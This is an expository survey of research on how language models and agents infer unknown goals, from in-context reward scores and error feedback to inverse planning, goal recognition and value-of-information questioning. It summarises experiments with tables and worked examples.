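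These results do not show that the models discovered an unknown objective, because the Game of 24 prompt stated the rules and GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself by rating how likely each step was to lead to 24. A harder test gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked for their abstracts. It was scored on the share of the real abstract's wording that it reproduced. After 200 rounds its score reached 0.59, against 0.46 for Reflexion and 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts. The model could not have memorised these abstracts, so the scores probably helped. But this measure does not penalise extra words, so part of the gain may have come from writing longer abstracts. The comparison also included no run with scrambled scores.

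*Reward Is Enough* also tested whether Qwen3-32B processes the scores internally. The researchers assigned high and low scores to the model's attempts at random. Of the attention heads they examined (components that determine which earlier text the model draws on), 29% responded differently to high and low scores, compared with 5% expected by chance. The scores therefore affect the model's internal processing, but this result doesn't show how much they influence its next attempt.

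### Scrambling the scores

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested that influence directly. Qwen-3.5-9B made repeated attempts at 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks: ScienceWorld and two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A program's score was the share of tests it passed. The researchers showed the model its true scores in some runs, random scores in others, and no scores in others. In the remaining runs, they flipped the scores so that the best attempt appeared to be the worst.

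The model clearly did better with true scores than when it started afresh each time. But it improved almost as much with flipped scores, and replacing the true scores with random ones or removing them made no detectable difference. On MBPP+, the final result was 0.028 higher with true scores than with random ones on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.098), so a small benefit from true scores is still possible.

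Kwon and colleagues then gave six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same five attempts with different scores attached. Of 360 combinations of model and programming task, 213 showed no improvement over starting afresh. Another 133 improved, but did at least as well with random or flipped scores as with true ones. Only 14 did best with true scores. This test is biased against finding an effect, because it counts ties as evidence that the score did not matter, and a model that solves a task perfectly in every condition always ties. When attempts accumulated over many rounds, about half of the MBPP+ tasks that showed improvement had their best results with true scores. If there were no ties, chance alone would produce at least a third.

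### How copying can look like learning

If scores contribute so little, something else in the context must produce the improvement. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the model imitates earlier attempts. They showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier programs for a task, sampled 500 new ones and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten.

| Context | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt | Copies of any of the ten |
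|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.7% | 1.1% | 16% |
| Attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% | 34% |
| Attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% | 31% |
| True scores and an instruction to try something different | 2.4% | 2.3% | 30% |
| Written reflections instead of attempts | 0.5% | 1.9% | 12% |

The scores shifted copying in the right direction, but only slightly. Showing the worst attempt without a score raised its log-probability by 0.416 per token. The increase was 0.360 when the attempt was shown with its true low score and 0.474 when it was mislabelled as the best. The difference between those labels, 0.114, is about a quarter of the effect of showing the attempt without a score. An attempt's position in the context could matter more. Moving the best attempt to the end increased how often the model copied it, from 3% to more than 13%.

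A model can score higher over repeated attempts by copying its earlier answers, even if it doesn't use the scores those answers received. Suppose a model writes the correct program 40% of the time and each of six wrong programs 10% of the time. Ten attempts will contain, on average, four correct programs and one of each wrong kind. A model that copied one of the ten at random would still be right only 40% of the time, but one that copied the most common program would usually be right, and its results would improve as attempts accumulated. On a task where its most common answer was wrong, copying that answer would make its results worse.

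Attempts with their middle lines shuffled worked about as well as intact ones, so copying whole programs cannot be the full explanation. On MBPP+, the average score was 0.243 with shuffled attempts, 0.245 with intact ones and 0.122 with attempts at a different task. Earlier attempts may mainly supply useful fragments and show what kind of answer the task requires. The ScienceWorld results are harder to interpret because the transcripts include the environment's responses. Even without scores, those responses provide evidence, such as a message that an action had no effect.

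The two studies are partly compatible. *Reward Is Enough* shows that keeping scored attempts in the context can work better than self-criticism, and some of its experiments used models larger than Qwen-3.5-9B, which produced most of Kwon and colleagues' results. Its test with unseen abstracts is still the best evidence that a numerical score can guide a model towards something it does not know. However, Kwon and colleagues, who did not test models with more than 100 billion weights, show that rising scores do not establish that a model has learned from its rewards, just as winning a game level does not establish that an agent knows why it won.

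The harness can also use scores to choose which earlier attempts to show the model. On the programming tasks, Kwon and colleagues got better results from showing the model its highest-scoring attempts than from showing it the lowest-scoring ones. In ScienceWorld, they replaced the numbers with labels ranging from "failure" to "success", and flipping these labels did hurt performance. The model therefore seems to use an evaluation more readily when it is written in words.

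### Good and bad surprises

*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on three tasks from cognitive psychology in which the learner finds out from outcomes which actions are rewarded. The models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from those that were worse. The effect reversed for counterfactual feedback, which shows what would have happened under another choice, and disappeared when the task did not imply that the model was making the choices. Both the effect and its reversal favour the option the model has already picked, because they give more weight to that option's successes and to the failures of the alternatives.

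A simple formula shows how such an asymmetry distorts a belief. Write V for the expected reward of an option and r for the reward it has just given:

V ← V + α₊(r − V) if r is above V

V ← V + α₋(r − V) if r is below V

If α₊ is 0.3 and α₋ is 0.1, and an option gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the agent will come to expect a reward of around 0.75 from it instead of 0.5. An agent with this bias could keep pursuing a wrong goal because occasional good scores outweigh frequent bad ones.

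Researchers can also find this bias where none exists. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, took choices made by an unbiased Bayesian learner and fitted them with a model that has separate, constant learning rates for good and bad surprises. The fit still showed a bias, because a Bayesian learner changes its estimates less as evidence accumulates. With a uniform prior about a coin, its estimate moves a third of the way towards the first result but only a twelfth of the way towards the tenth. It therefore switches between options less often than a learner with a constant rate, as a biased learner also does. Godara studied this problem in research on people, but it would affect any study of language models that used the same method.

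Schubert and colleagues found similar patterns in networks trained to learn from rewards across many tasks, which suggests that the asymmetry may sometimes be useful. No direct replication on current models seems to exist. The closest recent work, *OptimismBench* (2026), measures whether models favour positive outcomes when they estimate probabilities. It found optimism in 14 of 16 models and pessimism in two Anthropic models, Opus and Sonnet. These biases affect forecasts rather than updates, but they vary enough between models that the 2024 result may not apply to every newer one.

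### Repeating a call that has just failed

An agent that receives an error message should become less likely to make the same tool call again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite in six small models with 0.135 to 1.7 billion weights. He gave them tasks in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars, and compared the probability of a faulty call before and after the transcript recorded its failure:

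corrective gain = ln P(failed call | context before) − ln P(failed call | context after)

A positive gain means that the record of the failure made the failed call less likely. The average gain was −17.38, or about −1.03 per token, so the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The rate after the failure varied widely between models, from 43% for the smallest to zero for two of the others.

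To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded, and most of the increase in repetition remained. In the office tasks, the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. Marking the call as a failure changed little, and in a second set of tasks, which involved repairing faulty programs, it slightly reduced repetition. The models could therefore register the error and still copy the call. An observer who inferred their beliefs from their actions would wrongly conclude that they still believed the call was right.

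This explanation predicts that changing the message will help less than removing the call's text. Adding the tool's correct format and a hint to the error message made no clear difference to the probability of repetition, and neither did telling the model not to repeat failed calls. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 tasks, always choosing its likeliest token:

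| What the harness did with a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Kept both and told the model not to repeat it | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced it with a short description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Deleted it | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Kept it but blocked the model from writing it again | 8% | 12% | 42% |
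| Used the description and the block | 7% | 4% | 33% |

Deleting the failed call made repetition much worse because it restored the context that had produced the call. A model that always picks the most likely token will respond to the same context in the same way, though random sampling would weaken this effect. Blocking the call reduced repetition most clearly, but it did not always lead the model to try a different approach. In one run, the model kept making the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument.

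Less repetition did not lead to more completed tasks. Nearly a fifth of the model's actions were prose where the harness needed a tool call, and changing the record of failures could not fix that. The instruction not to repeat calls did raise the success rate, but its effect on repetition was unclear. Gumaan declined to explain this result because there were only 24 tasks.

Larger models within the same family copied less, so the problem may disappear in the larger models that companies use for demanding work. A line fitted to the six results predicts no copying at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan treats the line as evidence only that copying decreases with size.

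### What language adds to a score

An agent can learn from an error message why an attempt failed, which it cannot learn from a score alone. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, calculate how much this helps. In their framework, the agent receives feedback in words but never sees the reward. Each of its hypotheses specifies which actions earn rewards and what feedback they would produce, and the agent checks which hypotheses are consistent with the feedback so far. For example, if an agent bets on heads and hears "match", it can rule out a coin that never lands on heads. It would learn more about the remaining possibilities from a comment that the coin seems to favour tails.

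Xu and colleagues apply the framework to a problem whose solution has L steps, with n options per step. They measure difficulty by the longest series of attempts in which hypotheses that fit all the earlier feedback can still disagree about the next reward. The last column below is for a problem with four steps and ten options per step, where the agent's first attempt goes wrong at step 3.

| Feedback | How difficulty grows | Solutions still possible in the example |
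|---|---|---|
| The attempt is wrong | nᴸ | 9,999 |
| The first mistake is at step 3 | n × L | 90 |
| The correct option for step 3 | L | 10 |
| The full solution | Constant | 1 |

A score of zero rules out only one of the 10,000 possible solutions. Feedback that locates the first mistake in the third step also confirms the first two steps, so the difficulty no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that learning from feedback is no harder, by their measure, than learning from rewards, provided that the feedback distinguishes between hypotheses that predict different rewards. This guarantee does not cover feedback unrelated to the task.

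The theory's large gains come from feedback by a person or program with information that the agent lacks. Numerical scores worked better than written criticism in *Reward Is Enough*, but this does not contradict the theory, because the models in that comparison wrote the criticism themselves, and a model that lacks the answer cannot locate its own mistake.

The agent must also use the feedback, which Gumaan's small models often failed to do even when the error message named the right argument. Xu and colleagues' method, HELiX, makes the use of feedback more explicit. A language model generates several hypotheses that fit the feedback and suggests the best action for each, then a model scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest score under any hypothesis, which encourages it to explore,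 because models often explore too little. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HELiX earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than a version that acted on a single hypothesis.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the agent's hypotheses include the true one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how well current models can generate varied hypotheses that fit what has happened so far. If a model proposes several versions of the same wrong objective, they may all lead to the same action, and HELiX will stop exploring because they agree.

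## Inferring what a person wants from their choices

When a person chooses between options, an agent sees what she picked and what she passed over, and has to infer her goal without a score or an explanation. One method for doing this, inverse planning, assumes that people tend to act in ways that serve their goals. It calculates how likely the observed action would be under each possible goal, then updates the agent's belief with Bayes' rule.

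### Inverse planning

People make mistakes, so researchers often model them as noisily rational, meaning that they usually take the best action for their goal but sometimes take another. Write U(a, g) for how well action a serves goal g. The probability that someone with that goal takes that action is then

P(a | g) = exp(β U(a, g)) / Σ exp(β U(a′, g))

The sum covers every action a′ she could have taken. If β is 0, she chooses at random. The larger β is, the more consistently she takes the best action.

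Suppose a traveller can take a cheap, slow flight or a fast, expensive one. The agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the goal of saving money and 0.3 to the goal of saving time. Each flight has a utility of 1 for the goal it serves and 0 for the other. If β is 2, she picks the flight that suits her goal 88% of the time. She picks the fast flight, and the probability that she wants to save time rises to

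0.3 × 0.88 / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12) = 0.76

The same choices lead to different beliefs if the agent assumes a different β:

| β | Picks the flight that suits her goal | P(save time) after one fast flight | After two fast flights | After two fast and one cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Infinite | 100% | 1 | 1 | Undefined |

An agent that assumes people never err becomes certain of a traveler's goal after one choice. If she then takes a cheap flight that conflicts with that goal, her choices together are impossible under both goals the agent considered, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

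How much the agent can learn from a choice also depends on the available options. If there were only one flight, she would take it whatever her goal, and the agent would learn nothing from her choice.

The agent must also consider what the person knew when she acted. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) includes a test of this. A simulated person walks away from an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one that he can't yet see, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. His route suggests that he prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican, which was also available, although his meal alone would suggest that he likes Chinese food best. If the Japanese restaurant had been open when he turned back, the same route would not fit any strong preference.

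### Dividing the work between a model and a program

A language model can make this whole inference in one answer, or do part of it and leave the rest to a program. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham propose LAIP, a method in which a language model lists hypotheses about what the person wants and estimates how likely each possible move is under each hypothesis. A program then computes the posterior.

In the restaurant test, GPT-4o considered 20 hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 5%. With LAIP, the correct ranking of the three cuisines ended at 48%. When GPT-4o stated the posterior directly, it gave that ranking 1.2%, below the starting 5%. The ReAct and Reflexion designs gave it 3.7% and 0.3%. Both raised the probability that the person preferred Chinese food, which he finally ate.

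Gelpí and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They used ten different routes and compared each version's probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The table gives the correlations for five of the seven models.

| Model | LAIP, program computes posterior | LAIP, model computes posterior | LAIP steps in one prompt | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Direct answer |
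|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from instructions to estimate likelihoods before drawing a conclusion, and the rest came from separate queries for each hypothesis. It did not need a program to do the arithmetic, but the smaller models benefited from one too. These figures measure agreement with an ideal observer that relies on one account of how people behave. It assumes that the person thinks an unseen restaurant is open with probability 0.95, and that the person moves at random 1% of the time.

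LAIP still needs its designers to decide which unknowns matter, such as whether to model what the person believes as well as what he wants. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate that decision. Their method starts with the fewest hidden variables that could answer the question. A language model proposes values for each variable and estimates the conditional probabilities, from which the method calculates a posterior. It then scores the result:

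U = −H(posterior) − α × (number of hidden variables)

If the score is too low, AutoToM adds a variable, such as the person's goal, or includes an earlier step of the story. In one example, a florist sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey damages them, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. The first model includes only what she may have seen and what she believes, and it assigns a probability of 0.5 to her believing the roses are fresh. AutoToM then adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged.

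Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about people's beliefs, goals and actions, with GPT-4o supplying the hypotheses and likelihoods:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 88.3% |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| Average | 63.4% | 80.9% |

A version in which people specified the variables for each benchmark averaged 82.7%, so automating that choice reduced accuracy only slightly. The gain was largest on MMToM-QA, which has long descriptions of someone searching an apartment for an object. LAIP also improved results on that benchmark's questions about goals, from 34.0% for GPT-4 alone to 67.5%, while people scored 74.0%. The improvement was much larger when the searcher had just revised a belief (from 2.7% to 80.4%) than when the searcher had a false belief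 (from 42.7% to 46.6%).

AutoToM uses a score that rewards certainty to decide when to stop, but a posterior can be certain and wrong if the hypotheses or likelihoods are poor. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and can give inaccurate likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar.

Having a model track explicit hypotheses about a person's thoughts does not always improve its inferences about their goals. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), a model keeps four such hypotheses and rates how likely each new action is under each one, on a six-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It then summarises the weighted hypotheses in words instead of computing an exact posterior. On MMToM-QA, adding this method to Llama 3.3 70B's ordinary step-by-step reasoning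 raised its accuracy on belief questions from 49% to 79% but lowered its accuracy on goal questions from 45% to 36%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on goal questions rose from 29% to 47%.

### Recognising a goal from part of a plan

In most of these tests, the model reads a story and answers a question about it. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested how a model's conclusion changes as it sees more of what someone does. They used problems from four planning domains, each a formal description of a small world and the actions possible in it. Blocks World involves stacking blocks, and Driverlog involves drivers, trucks and packages. Dock-Worker Robots has very long plans with many objects to track. Campus is a simple domain with two candidate goals per problem, while the other three averaged between 7 and 20.

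Each model received the rules, the starting state, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions from a complete plan, in order but with gaps. It had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to one, and return the highest-scoring goal or goals. Gusmão and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it included the true goal. For comparison, they ran a conventional program that works out which actions each goal requires and counts how many of them have occurred.

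| Share of actions seen | Conventional program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B's lead at 10% of the plan is partly an effect of the scoring, because it returned 4.9 goals on average and the conventional program returned 1.3. Returning several goals is often the right response to so little evidence. In Blocks World, 10% of a plan was fewer than two actions, and there were about 20 candidate goals. GPT-OSS-20B returned an average of 6.6 of them and included the true goal 63% of the time. Picking that many at random would include it about a third of the time.

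GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, became less accurate when it was shown 30% of the actions instead of 10%. The average number of goals in its answer fell from 4.6 to 2.0, and it often dropped the true one. In one Blocks World problem, it correctly narrowed the list to four candidates, then chose a single wrong one.

GPT-4o used additional evidence, but badly. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it failed to use the additional evidence at all, since it was equally accurate with 10% and 100% of it. This is slightly too harsh, because with all the evidence GPT-4o also listed fewer goals, 1.8 on average instead of 4.1, and a model that learned nothing would have been right less often with the shorter list. Still, when GPT-4o saw one action that several goals explained equally well, it could pick one of them and justify the choice with false statements about the rules. In other cases,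 it identified relevant facts in its explanation but didn't use them in its scores.

The amount of reasoning may explain much of the difference between models. The prompt asked for scores before an explanation. GPT-OSS-20B generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 generated around 1,000, which suggests that GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length before answering. But long output was not enough, because Qwen 3.5 9B generated even more tokens and often returned an empty answer.

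The prompt also did not say that actions might be missing. A plan with gaps can look impossible, as when someone puts down a block she never picked up. Qwen sometimes declared the sequence impossible and refused to continue. In one such case, GPT-OSS-20B gave every goal the same score, although the actions it had seen were still evidence about the goal. A clearer prompt might therefore prevent some of these failures.

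### Learning a user's preferences over several rounds

An agent that serves the same person repeatedly can learn from her earlier choices. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with their flight-recommendation task. An assistant has five rounds to learn a user's preferences from her choices among three flights. There are 624 possible simulated users, each with different preferences. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers. The ideal Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely.

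| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Most of the models learned little after the first round, and neither telling them to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five made a meaningful difference. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Qiu and colleagues did not test newer models trained specifically to reason in words.

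They then fine-tuned three small models to imitate the Bayesian assistant's guesses. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 76%, compared with 61% when it was trained on the users' true choices instead. The Bayesian training also made Gemma more sensitive to how informative a choice was. For instance, a choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals more about the user's attitude to price than a choice between flights that differ in every respect.

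The models could apply what they had learned to other tasks:

| Final-round accuracy | Untrained | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B, hotels | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, web shopping | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% |

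The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with four features such as price and distance from the centre. Web shopping is a stronger test because it uses descriptions of real products and the user may want anything from a machine-washable shirt to a particular size. It would be hard to list every possible preference for a Bayesian program. The models did better still when Qiu and colleagues trained them directly on shopping, so the skill transferred only partly.

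Qiu and colleagues also divided the work between the model and a program. The simulated user asked the model questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?", and the program chose flights based on the model's answers. This generally produced better recommendations than asking the model to choose a flight.

In October 2026, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* tested whether the trained versions of Gemma rely on their beliefs about the user when they recommend a flight. The researchers altered a model's activations to resemble those for users with a particular preference, such as low prices. They checked whether its recommendation changed when the ideal assistant's would and stayed the same otherwise. Averaged over the two kinds of case, the version trained on Bayesian guesses responded correctly 77% of the time,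 and the version trained on true choices did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

### Inconsistent choices and missing goals

All these methods assume that a person's choices reflect a goal, and that the agent can consider that goal. Qiu and colleagues tested the first assumption with 500 people acting as users, who stated their preferences about flights and then chose a flight from each of five sets of three. Every assistant was much less accurate than with simulated users, because people's choices often contradicted the preferences they had just stated. People may have chosen carelessly or described their preferences poorly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

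The fine-tuned models predicted people's choices better than the Bayesian assistant whose guesses they were trained on. Like the agent with infinite β, that assistant rules out any set of preferences incompatible with a choice, so one careless choice can eliminate the user's true preferences. The fine-tuned models were evidently less strict. However, they outperformed the untrained models in only some model families. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because most people share some preferences, such as for cheap flights, but they did not improve as they saw more choices.

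Random errors do limited harm if they are rare. When *Bayesian Fine-tuning* replaced one of a simulated user's choices with a random one, the trained models agreed with the ideal assistant about as often as before. Replacing three choices reduced their agreement. Agreement measures only whether the models respond to errors as the ideal assistant does, and the errors may mislead both. Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful. If a traveller always takes the first flight on a list that starts with the cheapest, even an agent that allows for random mistakes will become confident that she wants to save money.

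If the true goal is missing from the agent's list, Bayes' rule still makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to one, and the agent comes to favour whichever wrong goal best predicts what it sees. Gusmão and colleagues avoided this problem by always including the true goal and never showing a false action, so their results come from favourable conditions.

One remedy is to add a hypothesis that the person wants something else. Suppose the agent gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.1 and assumes that, if it is true, she picks each flight with probability 0.5. If she alternates between fast and cheap flights, neither a wish to save money nor a wish to save time explains her choices well. With β at 2, the probability that she wants something else rises to 0.39 after four choices and 0.60 after six.

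In Gelpí and colleagues' test of open-ended inference, an office worker has to guess a colleague's favourite food from four meals. The colleague likes Thai and Indian food but chooses it only once, because at other times she is, for example, ill or in a small town with few restaurants. GPT-4o with LAIP gave these two cuisines a combined probability of 37%, compared with 5% when GPT-4o answered directly. The direct answers mostly favoured cheap or plain food, as if she had chosen freely each time. LAIP gave 6% to the hypothesis of an unknown favourite, which was reasonable because her true preferences were on the list. The test covered only one invented person, so it does not show whether LAIP would notice a missing goal.

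A catch-all hypothesis fails when the missing goal leads to the same choices as a listed one. Suppose the traveller is collecting points with one airline, whose flights happen to be the fast ones. After a few bookings, the agent will be nearly certain that she wants to save time. Its recommendations will keep succeeding, and each similar booking will make it more certain. To discover its mistake, it would have to offer her a choice between a slow flight with that airline and a fast one with another, or ask why she chose as she did.

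## Choosing actions and questions that reveal the goal

An agent that only waits for evidence may never discover that it has the wrong goal. For example, it may think a traveller wants to save time when the traveller is really loyal to one airline. The agent can learn faster by choosing actions or questions whose results depend on the goal. To do so, it has to estimate how much it would learn from each option and judge when learning more is worthwhile.

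### Expected information gain

After its failure at the green square, the agent in the puzzle game gave that goal a probability of 0.07, the pattern 0.70 and the objects 0.23. The expected information gain of an action a is the average amount by which its result will reduce the entropy of this belief b:

EIG(a) = H(b) − Σ P(o | a) × H(bₒ)

The sum covers every possible observation o, and bₒ is the belief after seeing it. Here H(b) is 1.13 bits. Suppose the agent completes the pattern, and the level ends only if that is the goal. If the level ends, no uncertainty remains. If it doesn't, which happens about 30% of the time, the agent assigns probability 0.24 to the green square and 0.76 to the objects, leaving 0.80 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.24 bits, and the expected gain is 0.89 bits.

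| Action | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| Complete the pattern | 0.89 bits |
| Clear all the objects | 0.78 bits |
| Return to the green square | 0.38 bits |
| Press a key that has the same effects under every goal | 0 bits |

These figures use unrounded probabilities, such as 0.695 for the pattern, and assume that the agent makes no mistakes. With the 5% error rates from the original example, completing the pattern yields only 0.62 bits.

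An unpredictable result is not necessarily informative. If the key in the last row flashed a random colour, the agent could not predict the colour, but seeing it would reveal nothing about the goal.

### Information that changes no decision

Suppose a traveller wants an earlier flight because of either a meeting or a dinner, with equal probability, and the same flight suits both. Asking which it is would yield a full bit of information, but the agent would book the same flight whatever she answered. The value of information measures how much an answer improves the decision. With U(a, g) again standing for how well action a serves goal g, the best the agent can expect from acting on belief b is

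V(b) = max over a of Σ b(g) × U(a, g)

and the value of asking question q is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

where y is a possible answer and b_y the belief after hearing it. The question about the meeting has a value of zero. Now suppose the agent gives Friday a probability of 0.8 and Thursday 0.2, and the right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Acting immediately is worth 8 on average, and asking first is worth 10, so the question is worth 2. If the right booking were worth only 1, the answer would carry the same 0.72 bits, but the question would be worth 0.2.

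*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful.

The formula for VoI assumes that the agent acts straight after the answer, so it can undervalue good questions. For example, an agent might have to guess which of 100 equally likely animals someone has in mind, with one point for a correct guess. If half of the animals are mammals, "Is it a mammal?" yields 1 bit of information, while "Is it an alpaca?" yields 0.08 bits. Yet either question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so both have a VoI of 0.01 points. The mammal question is better only because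 it makes later questions more useful.

### Estimating the value of a question

In January 2026, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this formula into a method that works with an ordinary language model and needs no extra training:

1. The model states a probability for each candidate goal.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
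3. For each candidate goal, it predicts how the user would answer each question if that were her goal. Weighting these predictions by the model's belief gives the probability of each answer.
4. The method adds each imagined answer to the conversation, and the model states its probabilities again.
5. The method calculates the value of each question and subtracts a fixed cost for asking.
6. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

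Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two guessing games. The agent earned 1 point for identifying one of 100 animals and 10 points for diagnosing one of 15 diseases. The scores below are for ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the points deducted for all the questions.

| Strategy | GPT-4.1, cost 0.01 | GPT-4.1, cost 0.05 | Gemini, cost 0.01 | Gemini, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
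| Ask nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 10.26 | 2.89 | 5.96 | 3.79 |
| Best fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 | 5.40 | 1.75 |
| Ask until confident, best threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 | 5.38 | 2.21 |
| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 | 7.38 | 4.05 |

The value-of-information method beat every alternative in three of the four columns, even though the researchers picked the best fixed number of questions and the best confidence threshold afterwards. One pair of games shows why the number of questions should depend on the stakes. An agent that asked until it was 90% confident stopped after nine medical questions with the wrong diagnosis, but asked 17 questions to identify an animal. Using the value of information, the agent asked 13 medical questions and eight about the animal, and was right both times.

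Results were more mixed on other tasks. When GPT-4.1 had to predict which flight a user would choose, it scored 0.35 with this method at a penalty of 0.01 per question, compared with 0.32 for the best fixed number of questions. On the third task, online shopping with details such as size or colour removed from the request, the method tied with the best threshold at a penalty of 0.01. At 0.05 it scored 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 for asking nothing.

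### When simulated answers mislead

When Dong and colleagues raised the penalty for each question to 0.20 in the guessing games, Gemini scored −0.96 with their method and 0 without questions. The method must have overestimated what the questions were worth, because an agent that estimated their value correctly would ask only when it expected to gain, and so would never do worse, on average, than one that asked nothing.

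GPT-4.1 also overestimated the value of questions in the animal game. With 100 equally likely animals, a yes-or-no question is worth 0.01 at the start, or 0.02 if "maybe" is also a possible answer. By this measure, an agent should ask no questions at a cost of 0.05 each, yet GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 on average. The overestimate helped here because a series of questions is worth more than the single-question calculation implies, but the same error becomes harmful when questions cost more.

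One likely cause is that the model updates incorrectly on answers it has only imagined. Suppose it gives a goal a probability of 0.70 and raises this to 0.80 whether it imagines a "yes" or a "no". The calculated gain from asking the question is then 0.10, although neither answer would change the decision. Correct updates would average out to 0.70. Falck and colleagues found that models violated this requirement, called the martingale property, over long generated sequences.

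The same model also produces both the simulated answers and the beliefs. If it is wrong about how patients with a certain disease describe their pain, it may choose an uninformative question and then misinterpret the reply. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases.

Real users may also be unable to answer an agent's questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore studies which missing information matters most and what makes a question answerable, using 700 underspecified software tasks. According to the paper, extra questions can add irrelevant or unusable information to the context, which offsets the benefit of useful answers.

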